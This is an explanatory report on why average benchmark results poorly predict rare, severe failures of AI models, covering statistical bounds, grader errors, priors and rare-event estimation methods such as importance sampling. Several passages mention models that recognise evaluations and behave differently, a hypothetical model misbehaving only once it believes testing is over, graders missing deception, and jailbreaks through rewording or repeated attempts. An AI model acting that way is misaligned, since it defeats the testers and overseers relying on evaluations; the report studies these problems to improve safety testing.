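# How well average test results predict rare, high-stakes behaviour in AI models

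## Averages, rare failures and the scale of deployment

Developers typically test a new AI model on hundreds or thousands of cases before they release it, and people then use it billions of times. Most test results are averages, such as the share of questions the model answered correctly or the share of harmful requests it refused. These averages predict fairly well how the model will handle an ordinary request. They are much worse at predicting failures that occur once in a million requests, and a few of those failures may do more damage than all the common ones together. Researchers are increasingly studying how much worse these predictions are and what testers can do about it.

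*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines an evaluation as a systematic assessment of a model's performance, capabilities, vulnerabilities or potential impacts, before or after deployment. Deployment means putting the model into operational use. The most familiar kind of evaluation is a benchmark, a standard set of tasks given to every model so that researchers can compare scores. For a safety benchmark, researchers usually write or collect a list of queries (a query is whatever the user sends, usually text), put each one to the model, often just once, and have a person or a second model mark the answer as acceptable or unacceptable. The failure rate is the share of unacceptable answers.

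The lists of test queries are short. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) gives their usual size as hundreds to thousands of queries. The main experiments in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) use 313 queries from StrongREJECT, a public benchmark of harmful requests. One of these queries asks for an email that would trick people into revealing their banking details. Anthropic used 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics to check whether its model Claude Sonnet 5.5 treats political views fairly.

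By mid-2025, people were sending about 2.5 billion messages a day, or 29,000 a second, to OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT, according to *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*, a United Nations University summary of research by Harvard, Duke and OpenAI. A test of 1,000 queries equals about a thirtieth of a second of that traffic. The number has probably grown since, because ChatGPT had some 700 million weekly users then and OpenAI now reports more than one billion across its products.

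An average-case result is the average score or failure rate over a set of typical test cases. The test distribution is the mix of situations those cases were chosen from, and the deployment distribution is the mix that arises in real use. The two can differ a good deal. The tail of a distribution is its rare end, where the worst or most extreme cases lie. Severity is how much harm a failure does, regardless of how often it happens.

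### Two ways for a failure to be rare

A language model usually writes its answer by picking each word, or piece of a word, at random from a weighted list of candidates, so the same query can get a refusal one time and a harmful answer the next. Jones and colleagues define the elicitation probability of a query x, written p(x), as the chance that a single answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. The average failure rate is the mean of p(x) over all queries in the distribution, and very different sets of probabilities can produce the same low mean.

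A failure can be rare because the input that triggers it is unusual. For example, Bengio and colleagues mention that a harmful request can get past a model's safety training when the user puts it in the past tense or writes it in a language that was uncommon in the training data. A failure can also be rare because the model only occasionally gives a dangerous answer to an ordinary input. Angell and colleagues point out that most safety testing has focused on the first kind. Testers assemble varied or hostile prompts, then look at one or a few answers to each.

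Angell and colleagues looked for the second kind by asking the same questions repeatedly. They first collected one answer to each of the 313 StrongREJECT queries, with the model always choosing its most likely next word. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the queries. They then drew 10,000 random answers to each query, and for 74.0% of the queries at least one answer was harmful. For Olmo-3-7B, another small model, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. None of the queries contained a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's safeguards.

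The exact percentages may be somewhat off because an automated judge graded the answers, and with 10,000 answers per query even a very good judge has many chances to make a mistake. If it wrongly flagged an average of one harmless answer in 10,000, those errors alone would give about 63% of the queries at least one flagged answer. The models are also small, so the figures do not carry over to the strongest current systems. Still, a query that looks safe after one answer can have an elicitation probability above zero, and one answer per query will seldom reveal it.

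### Two models with the same average

Two imaginary models show why the difference matters. Model A has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing on each query. Model B fails every time on 1 in 10,000 queries and never fails on the rest. The mean of p(x) is 1 in 10,000 for both.

Jones and colleagues define several measures of risk that help tell such models apart. The worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among n queries. The behaviour frequency is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a threshold, here one half. The aggregate risk is the chance of at least one failure when the model answers each of n queries once, which is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ), where pᵢ is the elicitation probability of query i.

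| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Average failure rate | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Chance that a test of 1,000 random queries shows no failure | 90% | 90% |
| Chance of at least one failure in 10,000 random queries | 63% | 63% |
| Behaviour frequency (threshold one half) | 0 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Worst-query risk among 1,000 random queries | always 1 in 10,000 | 0 in about 90% of samples, 1 in the other 10% |
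| Chance of at least one failure when someone sends one ordinary query 10,000 times | 63% | 0 |
| Chance that a query that failed once fails again on the next try | 1 in 10,000 | 1 |

An ordinary test can estimate only the first three rows, and the models are identical on those. A tester who sends each query once therefore cannot tell the models apart, however many queries are on the list. Sending one failed query a second time would almost certainly distinguish them.

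Someone who wants a harmful answer from Model A can repeat any query and will succeed after about 10,000 attempts on average. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors* describes a similar situation, in which a jailbreaking technique looks useless after failing thousands of times in an evaluation, then works after perhaps a million attempts in the real world. Repeating a failed query doesn't help with Model B. The attacker has to find a query that works, but that query then works every time, for anyone who learns of it. Model B's developer can block the query once they know about it, whereas Model A has no specific query to block, so its developer would have to screen the answers, limit how often people can retry, or train the model further.

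Real models lie between the two, with elicitation probabilities that are tiny for most queries and much larger for a few. Jones and colleagues find that much of the risk in deployment often comes from those few. The worst-query risk then tends to rise with the number of queries, and they use this pattern to extrapolate from small tests to large deployments.

### Frequency and severity

So far every failure has counted the same. If each of Model A's failures is a wrong date in a history answer, and one wrong date does 1 unit of harm, the expected harm is 1/10,000 of a unit per query. If instead one in every 1,000 failures is a million times worse, and the failure rate is unchanged, the pass/fail score stays the same but the expected harm per query rises about a thousandfold, to roughly a tenth of a unit. These severe failures account for 99.9% of that harm, but happen only once in 10 million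 queries. A test of 1,000 queries has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of including even one. Traffic of 2.5 billion queries a day would include about 250 daily.

Safety engineers in other industries treat risk as severity times likelihood, but AI benchmark designers mostly have not followed them. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 AI safety benchmarks and found that 166 of them, or 79%, rely mainly or entirely on the proportion of answers that pass or fail. Only 36 distinguish levels of severity, and only 14 of those give a principled reason for where the levels lie. Those reasons matter because a severity scale from 1 to 5 is not much use for calculating risk if nobody knows whether a 5 is five times or a million times as bad as a 1.

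Yu and colleagues also object to calling a benchmark's failure rate the "probability" of unsafe behaviour. They prefer a term like "observed frequency", because the number describes one set of prompts, is usually reported without a margin of error, and may not hold elsewhere.

### Three gaps between a test and real use

The expected number of failures in deployment is the number of queries multiplied by the average probability that a query from the deployment distribution elicits a failure. A test can differ from deployment in the number of queries, the mix of queries, and the probability that a given query elicits a failure.

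Tests have too few cases to reliably reveal rare failures. Jones and colleagues separate this problem from the others because it would remain even if testers could draw their queries from exactly the same mix as real users. In an example from Angell and colleagues, a model that receives a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer, will produce one harmful answer a day on average (though about 37% of days will pass without any). A test of 1,000 queries would almost certainly find none, and that result would only put an upper limit on the failure rate. Much larger tests have the same problem with rarer failures. In *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), which describes tests that replay real conversations with a new model, OpenAI acknowledges that a million samples would probably miss a failure that occurs once in ten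 million conversations. The chance of catching it at least once is about 10%.

Test situations also differ from real use, and the resulting error can go in either direction. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) notes that test designers often pick prompts because they are likely to cause failures. This is useful for finding weaknesses, but the resulting failure rate is a bad estimate of how often things go wrong in use. Suppose a model refuses 95% of the harmful requests in a benchmark, and such requests make up 1 in 1,000 of its real queries. If the real requests are about as hard to refuse as the test ones, the model will comply with a harmful request in about 5 of every 100,000 queries, a thousandth of the benchmark's 5% failure rate. Yu and colleagues recommend this kind of correction, but it helps only with requests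 that somebody has thought of. Of the 210 benchmarks in their review, 170 cover known risks defined in advance, and only two look for failures that nobody had anticipated.

Test results can be too optimistic for the same reason. Bengio and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers trained language models to sound warm and empathetic. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, but their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable models.

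Finally, Williams and colleagues note that models sometimes infer that they are being evaluated and act differently as a result. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. When it happens, p(x) is lower in the test than in use. Adding more queries does not correct this, because it only gives a more precise estimate of how the model behaves when it recognises a test.

### One failure or the total

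How much this matters depends on the kind of harm. Some harms add up. If a model occasionally gives people wrong information about their taxes, the damage is roughly the number of wrong answers times the harm each one does, and one more or one fewer makes little difference. The average failure rate is very nearly the right measure of such a harm, provided that it comes from the right mix of queries, and Models A and B would be about equally bad.

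Other harms do most of their damage the first time. Jones and colleagues write that for such high-stakes risks "even a single failure can be catastrophic". If a model gives somebody working instructions for a chemical weapon, a second copy of the same instructions adds little to the danger, so what matters is the chance of at least one success. That chance depends on how many people try and how often, and these attempts are far fewer than the model's total queries. Even so, keeping the chance of any success below 1% over 10,000 serious attempts requires an elicitation probability of no more than about one in a million per attempt. A tester who saw no failures in 1,000 attempts would have learned very little about whether the model meets that standard.

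## What a test run without failures can rule out

If a model passes n tests without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. For 1,000 tests, the bound is about 0.3%. To derive the rule, suppose that a randomly chosen query makes the model fail with probability p, and that the tests are independent. The model then passes all n tests with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. By convention, statisticians reject any p that would make a run without failures less than 5% likely, so the bound is the p at which (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. Because ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p when p is small, p ≈ 3/n.

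If a model passes 1,000 tests without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is 0.3%. At that rate, it would fail about 3 million times in a billion queries. A model that never fails would also pass all 1,000 tests.

The 95% describes the testing procedure. If the true failure rate were above 0.3%, fewer than one in twenty such runs would have no failures. This does not mean there is a 95% chance that the rate is below 0.3%. That chance depends on what else the tester knows about the model.

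Multiplying a failure rate by a volume of requests also requires deciding what counts as a failure. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, put 90 requests from various risk categories to several models, 100 times each. If only harmful answers count, Google's Gemma 3N E4B would cause about 5,400 incidents per 100,000 such requests and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B about 1,300. If failures to refuse count too, the figures are 19,500 and 1,700. Counting gibberish as well raises GPT-OSS-20B's figure to 7,800 and leaves Gemma's unchanged. Gemma's failure rate is therefore about four, eleven or two and a half times that of GPT-OSS-20B, depending on the definition. These rates apply only to risky requests, which are a small part of total traffic.

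Rarer failures need proportionally longer tests. A million tests would probably miss a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations, and a tester who wants a 95% chance of seeing it needs about 30 million. Importance sampling, which draws test cases from a source where failures are common and reweights the results, can sometimes reduce that number. A single occurrence may also not be enough for a tester to notice the failure. In their study of replayed conversations, Williams and colleagues assume that their automated audit reliably detects a new kind of misbehaviour only after at least ten occurrences. With about 700,000 conversations and an allowance for up to ten new kinds, the lowest rate they could reliably detect was about 1 in 35,000. The rule of three would have given 1 in 233,000.

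### Tests that repeat each other

In the rule of three, n is the number of independent tests, but long test lists often contain many versions of the same few ideas. A list of 1,000 queries might consist of 100 originals, each worded in ten ways. If the model always treats the ten wordings alike, the run contains only 100 separate results, and the bound is 3%, not 0.3%.

The effective sample size is the number of independent tests that would be as informative as the tests actually run. For n queries in groups of m, where results within a group have correlation r, survey statisticians calculate it as n / (1 + (m − 1)r). In the example, a correlation of 0.5 gives an effective sample size of 182 and a bound of 1.6% on the failure rate. This bound is cautious for a run without failures because, depending on how failures cluster, the same correlation could leave the equivalent of several hundred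 independent tests.

How much a tester learns from repeating a query depends on how the model fails. Suppose a tester puts 100 queries ten times each to the two imaginary models of the previous section. Model A has the same small chance of failing on every query, so this amounts to 1,000 tests. Model B either always fails on a given query or never does, so the same run amounts to only 100 tests. A tester who has seen no failures cannot know which kind of model they are testing.

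*The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) warns that ignoring even slight correlation between test results can, in the worst case, make reliability claims dangerously optimistic. A companion paper, *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), finds that additional tests without failures can eventually reduce a sufficiently cautious assessor's confidence. One interpretation is that after a very long run without failures, the system may be very reliable, or its results may be so strongly correlated that a system slightly worse than the target passes thousands of tests in a row. An assessor who can't rule out the second explanation has to give it some weight.

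### Mistakes by the grader

In large tests, another model usually grades each answer as a pass or a failure. If this grader catches only a share s of the failures, the tester sees a failure with probability sp instead of p, and the bound rises from 3/n to 3/(sn). For 1,000 tests, a grader that catches half the failures doubles the bound from 0.3% to 0.6%.

This bound assumes that the grader misses failures at random. If the grader misses every failure of some kind, such as a technical error that only a specialist would notice, then a run without recorded failures puts no upper limit on how often that kind occurs. Williams and colleagues note that graders often rely on a model's written reasoning to recognise deception, so graders may miss more deception if future models reason less openly.

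False alarms can hide real failures. Suppose the true failure rate is 1 in 100,000 and the grader wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless answers. In a million tests, it will flag about 1,000 harmless answers and at most about 10 real failures. The number of false alarms varies by chance by about 30 in either direction from one run to the next, so the total number of flags gives almost no evidence of whether it includes those 10 failures.

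Subtracting the false alarms works only if the tester knows their rate extremely well. An error of 1% in that rate would be as large as the true failure rate, and measuring it that precisely takes about 38 million harmless answers. Having people read the flagged answers takes much less work. A small team could read all 1,010 in a few days and find the 10 real failures, but they would miss the failures that the grader never flagged.

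### The argument from safety-critical software

Engineers who write software for aircraft and nuclear plants encountered the limits of failure-free tests decades ago. A well-known target in civil aviation is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft meeting this target would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft carries many critical systems.

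In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to show by testing that a system is reliable enough for life-critical use. A system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight runs for an average of ten billion hours, or about 1.14 million years, before it fails. Running 10,000 copies side by side would shorten the average wait for a failure to about 114 years, but budgets rarely allow more than ten copies.

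The common faults show up first in testing, so each later fault takes longer to find, and fixing it improves reliability less. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A fix can also introduce a new fault, so a careful tester restarts the count of failure-free tests after each fix. The same applies when a developer retrains a language model after a failed test. The result is strictly a new model, and it may pass the old test cases only because it has learned them.

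*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, makes a similar calculation for self-driving cars. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that self-driving cars are no worse takes 3 ÷ 0.0000000109, or about 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour, would need 12.5 years. This would only put an upper limit on the death rate. Measuring the rate to within 20% would require observing about 96 deaths, which at the human rate would take the same fleet 8.8 billion miles and 400 years.

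Language models are much easier to test in one respect. Butler and Finelli allow an exception for systems that rarely receive inputs in use but can process them quickly in a test. If a system gets one input a month and a test takes a tenth of a second, their million years of testing shrink to 16 days. Some of the most dangerous uses of language models fit this exception, because serious attempts to obtain instructions for a chemical weapon, for example, are rare compared with the number a developer can simulate.

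The standard from the previous section is a success rate of at most one in a million per serious attempt. By the rule of three, showing this takes 3 million attempts with no successes. Broadwater used about 1,800 tokens (pieces of words) per graded answer, so 3 million answers would take 5.4 billion tokens. At an assumed price of $5 per million tokens, that is $27,000, which any large developer can afford. It is much harder to produce 3 million attempts that differ from each other, resemble what a determined attacker would try, and are graded correctly. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) describe the same difficulty with conventional software in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a look back at their earlier paper. Cheaper computing had made very long simulated tests feasible, which made doubts about the test set-up and the grader more important. They also reject the idea, which others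 had attributed to them, that testing has one fixed limit on the reliability it can show. The limit depends on the system and on how much evidence people can practically collect. Testing reaches it much sooner for tasks in which a model works on its own for hours than for single answers.

### What the tester believed beforehand

The rule of three uses only the test results. Bayesian statistics lets the tester add other knowledge through a prior, which describes how plausible each possible failure rate is before the test. Updating the prior with the results gives the posterior. For pass/fail tests, a convenient prior is the Beta distribution, Beta(a, b), whose density at failure rate p is proportional to pᵃ⁻¹(1 − p)ᵇ⁻¹. After n tests without a failure, the posterior is Beta(a, b + n), with a mean of a/(a + b + n). Roughly, a and b act as counts of failures and passes the tester has already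 seen.

The table compares three priors after the same 1,000 clean tests.

| Prior | 95% bound before the tests | 95% bound after the tests | Expected failures in a billion queries, after the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1): all rates equally plausible | 95% | 0.30% | 1 million |
| Beta(½, ½): the "Jeffreys prior" | 99.4% | 0.19% | 500,000 |
| Beta(1, 1,000,000): confident of a very low rate | 0.0003% | 0.0003% | 1,000 |

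The first two priors are standard ways of expressing ignorance, yet their expected numbers of failures differ by a factor of two. With the third prior, the tests lower the expected failures only from 1,000 to 999. When there are no failures to count, the estimate depends mostly on the prior. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* therefore concludes that testers should put their real information into the prior. It argues that choosing a vague prior and an upper bound to be cautious can backfire when somebody uses the numbers in a further calculation.

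Littlewood and Strigini show that a test run without failures justifies little confidence in future reliability unless the observer has a strong prior. An observer who starts from complete ignorance and sees a system run for some time without failing should give even odds that it will run for the same time again. Even odds on a billion hours without failure therefore require a billion hours of testing without failure. Similarly, 1,000 test queries without a failure justify about even odds that the next 1,000 will also have none.

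In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2020) reply to the RAND calculation that manufacturers already know something about their cars before they go on the road. They doubt that anyone can justify a complete prior, so they ask for a single statement, such as "we are 90% confident that our cars are 100 times safer than human drivers". Their method, conservative Bayesian inference, considers every prior that fits the statement and uses the one that gives the least confidence after testing. RAND's figure of 275 million miles falls to 69 million with 90% prior confidence and rises to 476 million with 10%. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) explains that the result moves towards the ordinary Bayesian one if the tester can justify a more detailed prior.

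Good prior evidence therefore helps, but a fourfold reduction in the number of attempts needed is modest when the shortfall is a factor of a thousand. Under the one-in-a-million standard for weapon instructions, a tester who starts out 90% confident that the true rate is no higher than 1 in 100 million would, by the same formula, need about 750,000 attempts without a failure to finish 95% confident that the standard is met. A tester who can make only 1,000 attempts would have to start out 94.995% confident to reach the same 95%.

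### Prior evidence for language models

For cars, Zhao and colleagues suggest that confidence could come from a simple backup system that brings the vehicle to a safe stop. This system doesn't need machine learning, so engineers can verify it by conventional methods. The researchers add that nobody has a comparable way to prove the learned parts of the car correct.

A language model consists almost entirely of learned parts, but developers put ordinary software around it, and some of that software deserves confidence. For example, engineers can check line by line a program that will not release a payment without a person's approval. But filters that judge whether a text is dangerous are often learned models themselves, with unknown failure rates. Developers can therefore have strong prior evidence that a model cannot do some things, but much less about what it will write.

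A developer's record is another possible source of evidence. Littlewood and Strigini consider a development method that has succeeded in all n projects so far. If nothing else is known about its chance of success, the probability that the next project succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2), which is only 86% after five successes. This assumes that the new project is similar to the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini know of no good way to measure that similarity for software. In 2011, they still found little hard evidence that the recommended engineering practices work.

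Language models do have one advantage, a large record of past use. With billions of messages a day, a model's predecessor may already have revealed even very rare failures, if somebody noticed them. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) offers a formal way to combine priors with the expected mix of tasks, but it doesn't cover long conversations or agents, where each step depends on the last.

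The main weakness of a prior built from an older model's record is that the new model may behave differently. Williams and colleagues found that the previous model's failure rates were a good guide to those of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 in many categories. But between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, the rate of extremist content had risen about 18-fold, to 2 in 100,000 responses, while OpenAI's usual test of difficult prompts showed no failures for either model. Anyone using this kind of prior has to estimate how likely such a jump is, and a handful of releases provides little evidence.

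## Measuring failure probabilities too small to count

A tester who collects only a few answers to each prompt can estimate a model's average failure rate quite well but miss many of the prompts that sometimes cause a failure. Broadwater and Broadwater (2026), in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, gave 5,694 prompts from a safety benchmark to Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model from Alibaba, first five times each and then 150 times. The share of unsafe answers hardly changed, from 7.50% to 7.54%, but the number of prompts with at least one unsafe answer doubled, from 771 to 1,554.

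Repeated sampling can also change which of two models looks safer. When Angell and colleagues put their 313 harmful requests to Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, each model's single most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of requests. With a few random answers per request, Llama failed on fewer requests than Qwen. The order reversed after about 1,000 answers per request, and after 10,000 Llama had failed at least once on 74.0% of requests and Qwen on 63.9%. Such reversals can happen when one model has moderate elicitation probabilities on a few requests and another has tiny ones on many. Microsoft's Phi-4 started only slightly lower than the other two, at 1.0%, but reached just 27.1% after 10,000 answers per request.

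This experiment took more than 3 million answers per model, but a query with an elicitation probability of one in a million still had only a 1% chance of producing a failure. To measure probabilities that small, testers need a method other than counting.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling makes failures common, counts them, and then corrects for having made them common. The tester needs the original model and an altered version of it that fails more often. For a single query, the procedure has four steps:

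1. Draw k answers y₁, …, yₖ from the altered model.
2. Grade each answer, with h(y) = 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise.
3. Give each answer a weight P(y)/Q(y), where P(y) is the probability that the original model writes exactly this answer and Q(y) is the probability that the altered model does.
4. Add up the weights of the failed answers and divide by k.

The estimate of the elicitation probability is therefore

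(1/k) × Σ h(yᵢ) P(yᵢ)/Q(yᵢ).

If the altered model writes a certain harmful answer 2,000 times as often as the original does, each occurrence in the sample counts for only 1/2,000. This weighting cancels out the higher frequency, so the estimate is right on average as long as the altered model has a nonzero chance of writing every harmful answer that the original could write.

Suppose a tester draws 500 answers from the altered model, 100 of them (20%) are failures, and the failures have a mean weight of 0.0005. The original model's estimated failure rate is then 0.2 × 0.0005, or 1 in 10,000. With 500 answers from the original model, the tester would have had only about a 5% chance of seeing a failure. If all the weights were equal, the standard error would be about 9% of the estimate. Ordinary sampling would then need 1.25 million answers to be that precise.

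In practice, the weights are far from equal. The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so its weight is also a product, with one factor per token. If each token in a 100-token answer is on average about 7% less likely in the original model than in the altered one, the answer has a weight of 0.0005. For a 1,000-token answer, the same 7% gives a weight of about 10⁻³³. Small differences per token can make the weights of long answers vary by many orders of magnitude, and then a few answers determine the whole estimate.

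The ideal altered model would write only harmful answers, in the same proportions as the original model does. Every weight would then equal the elicitation probability, so one sample would be enough to measure it. Nobody can build this ideal model without already knowing that probability, so Angell and colleagues approximate the model. They compare the original model's internal activations on harmful and harmless requests and use the difference to make it refuse less often, a technique called activation steering. Stronger steering produces more failures but also more uneven weights. To reduce the unevenness, they mix in some of the original model's token probabilities, or have the altered model write only the beginning of an answer and the original model write the rest. Tokens written after the switch are equally likely under both models, so they don't change the weight. The researchers use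 a tenth of the queries to choose the best combination of settings.

Estimates from 1,000 importance samples per query mostly agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary samples. Overall, importance sampling reportedly needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and it could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. The method also worked for harmless but leading questions that sometimes cause a model to flatter the user or make up facts. It helped most where these failures were rarest.

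The comparison can't show how accurate the method is for much rarer failures. If a query produces 10 failures in 10,000 ordinary samples, the 95% confidence interval for its elicitation probability runs from about 0.05% to 0.18%. If it produces none, there is nothing to compare the estimate with, and the researchers left such queries out. Some of their estimates are far below 0.05%, including one of 5 in a trillion, which is too low to check with any practical number of ordinary samples.

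### The same request in other words

Because their estimates needed less computation, Angell and colleagues could test how much the wording of a query matters. They had another model, Grok-3, paraphrase 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to get around any safeguards. The elicitation probability often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one request about spreading prejudice, Llama's estimated probability was about 1 in 8 million with the original wording and 28% with the worst of the 25 paraphrases.

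Picking the highest of 25 noisy estimates exaggerates the effect, but ordinary sampling confirmed that it is large. The researchers sampled 100 answers to each of 100 requests. Llama gave at least one harmful answer to 11% of the requests in their original wording and to 61% in the wording with the highest estimate. For Phi-4, the share rose from 5% to 31%.

A very precise estimate for one wording is therefore little help in predicting how the model will handle the same request when other people word it differently. Testers need estimates for many wordings, which they can use to forecast the risk from queries they haven't tried.

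### Rare inputs

Research on this problem in language models began with rare inputs. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) made the model deterministic, so each input always gave the same output, and asked how often a random input would produce a particular output. They used tiny models with one, two or four layers. The inputs were random strings of, for example, English words or pieces of Python code, and a "failure" meant the model predicted a certain token next.

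The researchers chose target tokens with true probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, which they measured using 4.3 billion random inputs. They limited each estimation method to about 65,000 runs of the model, so ordinary sampling would usually produce no examples of a given target token.

They compared two approaches. Importance sampling over inputs searches for inputs that make the target token more likely, samples more of them, and reweights the results. Activation extrapolation instead uses only ordinary inputs. It records the model's internal activations on them, fits a statistical distribution to those activations, and calculates how often that distribution would produce the target token. The better version of activation extrapolation splits each of the 65,000 recorded activations into two parts and combines every first part with every second part, which gives 4.3 billion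 artificial activations to count from. This is valid only if the two parts are independent.

Importance sampling was more accurate than extrapolation. Wu and Hilton scored each estimate by r − ln r − 1, where r is the true probability divided by the estimate. A perfect estimate scores 0, one that is ten times too high scores 1.4, and one that is ten times too low scores 6.7. On the four-layer model, the best extrapolation method averaged 2.16, and giving every token the same well-chosen estimate averaged 2.62. The best importance sampling method averaged 1.48, which is still about as bad as overestimating every probability tenfold.

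The ranking also depends on how errors are scored. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) note that importance sampling over inputs often finds no example of the rarest outputs and so estimates their probability as exactly zero. Wu and Hilton's score is undefined at zero, so they first adjusted each method's estimates using the true probabilities, which a real tester would not have. Parulekar and Liu propose a score that allows zeros and lets the user decide how much worse an underestimate is than an overestimate. They also introduce a method that searches among activations instead of inputs. It often beats the older extrapolation method when both kinds of error count about equally, but the older method can win when underestimates count for much more, because it tends to overestimate. Someone checking for catastrophic failures might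 reasonably prefer the older method for that reason.

Wu and Hilton remain interested in extrapolation because importance sampling works only if the search finds failing inputs. Their example is a model that computes SHA-256, a standard cryptographic function that turns any input into a 256-bit string that looks random. Finding an input that gives one particular string is practically impossible, but it is easy to estimate that string's probability as about 1 in 2²⁵⁶. A model that misbehaves only when it sees convincing evidence that testing is over could pose a similar problem, since testers may be unable to produce that evidence. Extrapolation is still far from solving this problem. Even with many more samples, Wu and Hilton's version stayed less accurate than importance sampling, because the two parts of the activations are not really independent.

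### Approaching the tail in steps

Several methods from 2026 do not need a separate altered model. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) borrow one from statistical physics in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*. They start with an answer, cut it off at a random point, and have the model write a new ending. A rule then accepts or rejects the new version, favouring versions that score higher on the property of interest. After many rounds, this process (a Markov chain) produces answers from a "tilted" distribution, in which high-scoring answers are more common according to a known formula. They repeat this with several strengths of tilt and combine the results with ordinary samples to work out the probabilities without the tilt.

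The researchers tested the method on TinyStories-8M, a very small model trained on children's stories, to estimate how often it writes text that is very hard to read. Using about 400 million tokens each, the new method reached probabilities several orders of magnitude lower than ordinary sampling did. Some of these estimates changed by nearly 100% when the researchers doubled the length of the chains, so they consider the estimates right only to within an order of magnitude. Many of the least readable samples repeated one syllable dozens of times, which no story in the training data did.

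This method requires access only to the model's answers, so outsiders could use it on a commercial model. But it needs a score that rises gradually as an answer gets closer to failure, as reading difficulty does. A pass/fail grade doesn't work because nearly all answers get the same grade, leaving no way to identify which are closer to failure. Dorman and colleagues suggest using a smoother substitute, such as a second model's rating, but the method then works only as well as the substitute tracks the real failure.

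Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, also need only a model's answers, but they vary the prompt. Their method, RareTrap, splits one rare event into several more common ones. In one test, they estimated how often Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 would write at least 20,000 tokens in reply to a short prompt. They began with 1,000 random prompts, of which the top 10% produced more than 878 tokens. By making small changes to those prompts and keeping only the ones that stayed above 878, they got a new set of 1,000, of which the top 10% exceeded 1,719 tokens. The next level was 8,118 tokens, and 33.5% of the prompts in the last set reached 20,000. The estimate is the product of these shares:

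0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335 ≈ 1 in 3,000.

This took 3,700 queries. Ordinary sampling would have found about one such answer in that many. Eshra and colleagues found that their estimates agreed well with ordinary sampling in four other cases, but they have not checked the method on much rarer events.

The main difficulty is that the result depends on the prompts. RareTrap builds them from randomly selected tokens, and a second model determines which tokens are likely to appear. Changing the second model can change the result by up to two orders of magnitude. For Nvidia's Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2, the probability of an over-long answer was 54.5% with one set of prompts and 0.93% with another. Eshra and colleagues say their figures are suitable for comparing models on the same prompts, but not for predicting how often the behaviour will occur in real use.

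In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) apply a similar idea within a single answer. They sample only from the original model but regularly shift more of the computation to partly written answers that seem likely to end in failure. They identify these answers from the model's internal activations, so outsiders can't use the method.

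### Extrapolating from a less safe model

Developers usually have less safe versions of a model, such as the version from before safety training. In *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts* (2026), Pernice and Aranguri mix the token scores of a model and a less safe version in different proportions. They measure how often the mixtures comply with a harmful request, using only mixtures that comply fairly often. The logarithm of this rate falls roughly in a straight line as the safer model's share increases, so they extend the line to 100% to estimate that model's own rate.

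On Qwen 3 4B, the method needed up to 30 times fewer answers than ordinary sampling, and it beat importance sampling. The test measured whether the method could tell requests that the model sometimes complies with from requests that it refused 100,000 times in a row. This shows that the method ranks requests well, but not that its probabilities are accurate. The comparison with importance sampling is also limited, because that version sampled directly from the less safe model, without the adjustments that Angell and colleagues use to even out the weights.

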